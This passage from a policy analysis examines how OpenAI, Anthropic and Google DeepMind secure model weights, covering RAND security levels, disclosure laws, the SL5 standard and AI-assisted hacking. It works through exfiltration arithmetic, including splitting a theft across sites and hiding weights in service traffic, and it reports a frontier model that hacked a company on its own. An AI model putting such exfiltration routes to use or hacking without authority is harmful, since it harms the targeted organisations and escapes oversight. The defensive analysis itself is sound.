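| Trigger for stronger security | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction; automation of AI research | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; acceleration or automation of AI research |
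| Controls named | Encryption, approval by several people, rate limits, staff screening, sandboxes | Approval by two people, limits on outgoing data, software restrictions on staff devices | Mostly by reference to RAND's levels |
| Uses RAND's levels | No | No, its own ASL scale | Yes: SL2, SL3 and SL4 |
| Who checks | Outside auditors and testers; a board committee oversees safeguards | Independent reviewers and mock attackers, reporting to management | Google's internal governance bodies |

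None of the three companies promises to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Only Google DeepMind ties a particular capability to a RAND security level meant to protect against state attackers, and it only recommends that level.

### Whether the criticisms still fit

The best-known criticism of these texts is Nevo's essay, published by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). Nevo argued that the leading companies' commitments show they "do not currently plan to robustly secure their systems". As evidence, he cited OpenAI's description of a model rated High for biology, which would bring a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror events". Even for such a model, he wrote, OpenAI made "no commitments to any concrete security measures, benchmarks, or processes".

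The charge about measures and processes was too strong even for the April 2025 text, which required a second proof of identity, managed devices and outside audits, and it fits the May 2026 framework even less. The complaint about benchmarks has held up better. General standards such as ISO 27001 are benchmarks of a kind, but OpenAI has not published a test that would let outsiders judge which attackers its defences should stop. Nevo led the work on RAND's scale, so he unsurprisingly looks for commitments in that form, but it would matter which attackers a company can stop whatever scale was used.

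Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that bring a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The company reworded that capability in September 2025 but kept it at SL2, so the criticism also applies to the third version.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google DeepMind. Critics can attack its SL2 because it published a specific level, while nobody can say whether OpenAI's High standard is above or below SL2. Anthropic likewise drew criticism for excluding some insiders, which readers knew only because the company disclosed it. If critics fault specific commitments more than vague ones, companies will write vaguer commitments.

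AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, has criticized all three. Each company's text gives different grounds for criticism. OpenAI doesn't name the attackers it will protect against, Anthropic excludes the most dangerous ones, and Google DeepMind recommends a low security level for weapons capabilities.

Independent grades are of limited help in judging how well these companies protect their model weights. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had eight experts grade companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The six areas graded included risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, but security had no separate grade, so a company could improve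 its overall grade without making its weights any harder to steal.

### What the law makes companies disclose

The law partly shaped the form of OpenAI's May 2026 framework. CIO Dive reported that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for technical documentation that officials can review.

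The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It sets no minimum level of security, and companies may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and all three have signed it. Signatories must define a security goal that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, the point on which OpenAI is vaguest. Those attackers must include insiders and outsiders not backed by a state. OpenAI's May 2026 document, which it described as the public summary of its framework under the code, has no such goal, though several of its security headings follow the code's own. OpenAI may have given one to the EU's AI Office in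 the full version, since the code lets companies publish less than they submit.

Compliance can also be rather mechanical, because a company could adopt template wording without changing its defences. METR (2025) released a free template for such a framework, with example wording drawn mainly from the code. METR cautioned that it did not consider the template state-of-the-art or believe that the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

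OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should require developers of frontier models, and the companies that run those models, to secure the systems they control.

The two sets of rules differ most on when a company must report a theft. In California, a developer must report the exfiltration of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service might never meet that condition. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning about it. Regulators in Brussels could therefore know of a theft that the public had not heard about.

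## Whether state-proof security is possible and worth its cost

OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to work out its security level, but some have made estimates anyway. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most frontier companies at the end of SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. She was speaking on 30 May 2025 and gave no level for OpenAI. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with AI companies on reaching RAND's highest level, so she probably knows more about their defences than most outsiders. But she called the estimate her own and did not explain how she reached it.

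*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from after May 2025, contains a lower estimate for OpenAI itself, a guess that the company was "slightly above SL2". The guess is based on OpenAI's public statements, which did not specify which attackers the company could stop, so its security may have been better than they suggested. In 2026 attacksurfaceai put the industry at about SL3, without giving a basis, and added that OpenAI might be adopting a few SL4 measures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not use numbered levels but similarly concludes that security varies across the industry and "may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers".

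Neither these estimates nor the reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI at SL4, the first level meant to stop standard operations by leading states. The main disagreement is over whether OpenAI could reach that level and what it would have to give up to do so.

### Whether a fast-moving company can do it

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks that protection against the strongest states is out of reach for now. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, he wrote that if the best-resourced states made model weights a top target, the necessary security measures would be "extreme" and seemed "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". The newsletter Transformer later quoted this passage in *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*. The statement isn't neutral, because it helps to justify Anthropic's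 decision to drop its commitments to pause, but it is also an unusually frank admission about his own employer.

Much of the burden would fall on staff. Thiergart noted that many of the companies' engineers are not US citizens, that government clearances take too long, and that keeping teams as separate as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, commented in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup.

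Nevo replied in the same article that critics exaggerate how many people SL5 would affect. Most work at an AI company doesn't require reading the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups that work on them directly. How many researchers need that access is one of the main questions in the debate. OpenAI can protect the weights without turning the whole company into a secret facility if most researchers can use a restricted interface to its models, but not if many need to inspect and change the weights every day.

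Competition makes the drawbacks of strict security harder to accept. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so one that halved its research speed for security would soon fall behind. He wrote this soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. OpenAI has since accepted some delay. Ball, who had joined the company by then, said that some of its August 2026 restrictions on Astra slowed internal development and were "costly decisions", but right. Those restrictions held up parts of the work for weeks, but SL5 would impose limits for as long as a model needed protection.

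Some sceptics argue that no amount of spending can make security fully state-proof, because a company has to decrypt its weights somewhere to use them. That is probably true, but RAND's standard is lower. Even SL5 requires only a plausible claim that a system would stop most top-priority operations. Brundage also has a more modest aim, which is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them.

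### Why file size helps the defender

Brundage thinks weights are well suited to protection because they are large and few people need direct access to them. A weight file has to leave through a cable or on a disk, and the company can limit how fast data moves through a cable.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. Its weights take up 2 terabytes. The time needed to copy them out is the size of the file divided by the highest rate at which data can leave:

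| Cap on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time if compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

The thief would also have to avoid detection throughout. The last column shows the effect of compression. A thief can store each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but still useful.

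The example leaves out several other ways around the cap. If OpenAI keeps ten copies at separate sites with the same limit, a thief inside all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.3 days instead of 23. The cap also has to cover every way out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, draws on 21 experts and lists covert channels and the networks that administrators use to manage machines as possible routes. IAPS still calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size. A network limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

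A popular product also has to send out a lot of data. If a service produced 100 billion words a day at about six bytes a word, it would send roughly 7 megabytes per second. A thief who could hide the weights in that traffic would need to send only as much data as the service does in a little over three days. The company could split the traffic among many sites, each with a lower cap, but then it would have more copies to guard.

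Brundage compared weights with the private keys that secure internet commerce, which companies use constantly and rarely lose. Nevo told AI Frontiers that cryptographers have had decades of trial and error with keys and know that using a key 100 million times won't reveal it. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Brundage thinks better interfaces can solve this. In April 2025 Nevo knew of no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

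### A government-backed sprint

Nevo argued in an essay for the Institute for Progress that companies will not close these gaps on their own, because they bear only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or tampers with their models, and because those that spend heavily on security lose ground to rivals that don't. Brundage likewise wants governments to pay for some of the research, so that each company doesn't have to solve the same problems alone.

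Nevo proposed a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House that would make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it. Government agencies would help companies find flaws in their software, develop tamper-resistant hardware and improve staff screening. They would first build small pilot facilities for running models, then full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these centres and operate them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories.

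The testing would be the most intrusive part of IFP's programme for OpenAI. Every quarter, American intelligence and military hackers would attack strategically important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' credentials, and the company would have to fix critical flaws quickly. Otherwise, the programme would let OpenAI carry on as before until the company or the government decided that a model needed SL5. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it also means the government could pay for strong defences that nobody uses.

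### What the SL5 standard would require

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their SL5 standard in March 2026. It focuses on work that takes years to prepare. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The design has two parts: a network with no outside connections and, within it, "weight enclaves" that hold the most sensitive models. Only software that the company has tested and signed can run in an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Researchers can still run less restricted experiments elsewhere on the network. To adopt the standard, OpenAI would have to:

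- keep the protected models off the internet, so it could not offer them through ChatGPT
- place each enclave in a single building and move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites
- have two people with the highest internal clearance present whenever anyone is in a protected area
- build windowless, shielded rooms without wireless devices
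- ask chip makers for security features while they are still designing the chips

The standard would therefore change OpenAI's business less if the company used its most valuable models mainly internally. Thiergart and colleagues expect this, because their main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. They also acknowledge that the bandwidth cap works only if a model is much larger than the output it must send. A company could reduce that output by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

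The standard is a draft with large gaps. It leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. It acknowledges contributions from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, but says that acknowledgment doesn't imply endorsement. NIST, the US standards agency, has separately published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), with basic recommendations.

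The schedule may also be too slow. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research if companies continue on their present course. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

RAND has become more optimistic about one narrow use, running trained models. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for this use that engineers could build now with proven technology. The design uses devices that let data flow in only one direction and mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended. Because the software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be limited, RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and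 pilot projects. OpenAI could perhaps keep a finished model in such a facility, but the design does not cover training and would not suit a product with hundreds of millions of users. RAND has not tested the design by building it.

### Cheaper substitutes for stealing weights

This expense is justified only if stealing the weights would give a rival something it can't easily get another way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. Banerjee is more doubtful in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, self-described "hastily written" post, arguing that a stolen model adds little if freely available ones are only a couple of months behind. A thief would also struggle to sell access to the model, because OpenAI has more computing power and could undercut the thief's price.

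The gap is longer than that in some fields. Transformer reported an estimate by the biosecurity group SecureBio that the open Chinese model Kimi K3 was about eight months behind the best closed models in biology. But Kimi K3 refused only 26.9 percent of hazardous biology requests, while the top closed models refused over 90 percent. Someone who wants a model without safeguards and can accept an eight-month delay can therefore wait for an open one instead of stealing OpenAI's weights.

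Distillation is another substitute. Brundage thought people overstated its power, since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models even if its makers had used distillation. The evidence for its power has grown since then. In August 2026 Transformer described a paper on a flaw that exposed the full written reasoning of advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is much better training material than their answers alone. The researchers found signs that the makers of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, had used such reasoning, but called this evidence "suggestive but inconclusive". Someone had reported the flaw in May, and according to Transformer the companies had done nothing about it. Stronger protection for OpenAI's weights will do less to slow its rivals if the company leaves an easier route open.

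A thief could also target research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that these have no "size defense", and experts at their workshop said that even a major breakthrough could leak in a conversation at a party. Brundage accepts that companies can't protect most of these secrets, but notes that a rival still needs computing power to use them.

Model weights lose value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computation. If the weights took 6.3 years to leak, a rival could match the model by then with less than a five-hundredth. A strict bandwidth cap can therefore succeed without stopping a leak completely, as long as the weights lose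 their value before a full copy gets out.

### Why unreleased models are different

These substitutes are least useful for models that OpenAI has not released. Outsiders can't send an unreleased model the requests they would need to distil it, and there may not yet be an open model that matches it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney called such models "the crown jewels that adversaries desperately want to steal" and gave the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition in 2025, months before its planned release.

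The most valuable model to steal would be one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagined a future OpenAI model that made research five times faster. As a rough illustration, a rival who stole it and used it for six months would do 30 months' worth of research and gain two years. This assumes that the rival has enough chips and skilled staff, and that experiments don't slow the work down. But even a much smaller gain could be worth more than anything a rival could learn from a released model. The stolen copy would soon be out of date, but that wouldn't matter much because the thief could use it to build its successor.

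This points to a cheaper policy than securing everything at SL5. attacksurfaceai proposed stronger security for internal models that pose more risk than a company's best public one, strong enough to stop at least standard operations by leading states. Some of these internal models have no safeguards, because researchers use them for testing. OpenAI already accepts this principle in its framework for models at the Critical level, but attacksurfaceai warned that some internal versions might never be evaluated, and others might be dangerous without clearly reaching that level.

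OpenAI would face a harder choice when it wanted to sell such a model. Astra went on sale within days of OpenAI confirming that it had reached the Critical level. An isolated facility could have protected it before release, but not while it was serving customers over the internet.

### What AI hackers change

RAND's 2024 report defines each class of attacker by a combination of skill, people, time and money. AI that can hack weakens the link between these resources, because a small group can rent or run a model with skills it would once have had to hire people for.

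There is good evidence that this has begun. Thiergart said in May 2025 that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown security flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system. In 2026 attacksurfaceai wrote that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In a July 2026 RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Nevo said that a frontier model had just hacked an outside company on its own. He thought that models able to compromise a whole business network without a skilled human could become widely available within a year.

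Models that can hack would probably help the less capable classes of attacker most. An amateur with such a model could attack like a professional, and a criminal syndicate might collect zero-days in numbers that only states used to have. But AI doesn't give a syndicate a state's ability to tamper with hardware during shipping, intercept communications or protect its spies from arrest. A syndicate could therefore resemble OC4 when it attacks software but remain at OC3 in everything else. Leading states already have excellent hackers, so they would gain mainly by running more operations at once.

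Every class of attacker benefits when attempts take few resources, because an attacker can keep trying until one works. Defenders can learn from the failed attempts, but a company may not notice them all.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it should stop, so as AI makes attackers more capable, a system that met SL3 in 2024 might no longer meet it with the same defences. An estimate that OpenAI is near SL3 is therefore less reassuring in late 2026 than it would have been two years earlier, unless the reviewers allowed for how AI helps attackers.

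Defenders can use the same tools, but Nevo expects attackers to benefit more in the near term, because companies have to test and approve changes before they deploy them. OpenAI can use models that outsiders don't have yet to search its own systems for flaws. Most defenders lack this advantage, and OpenAI would lose it if someone stole those models.
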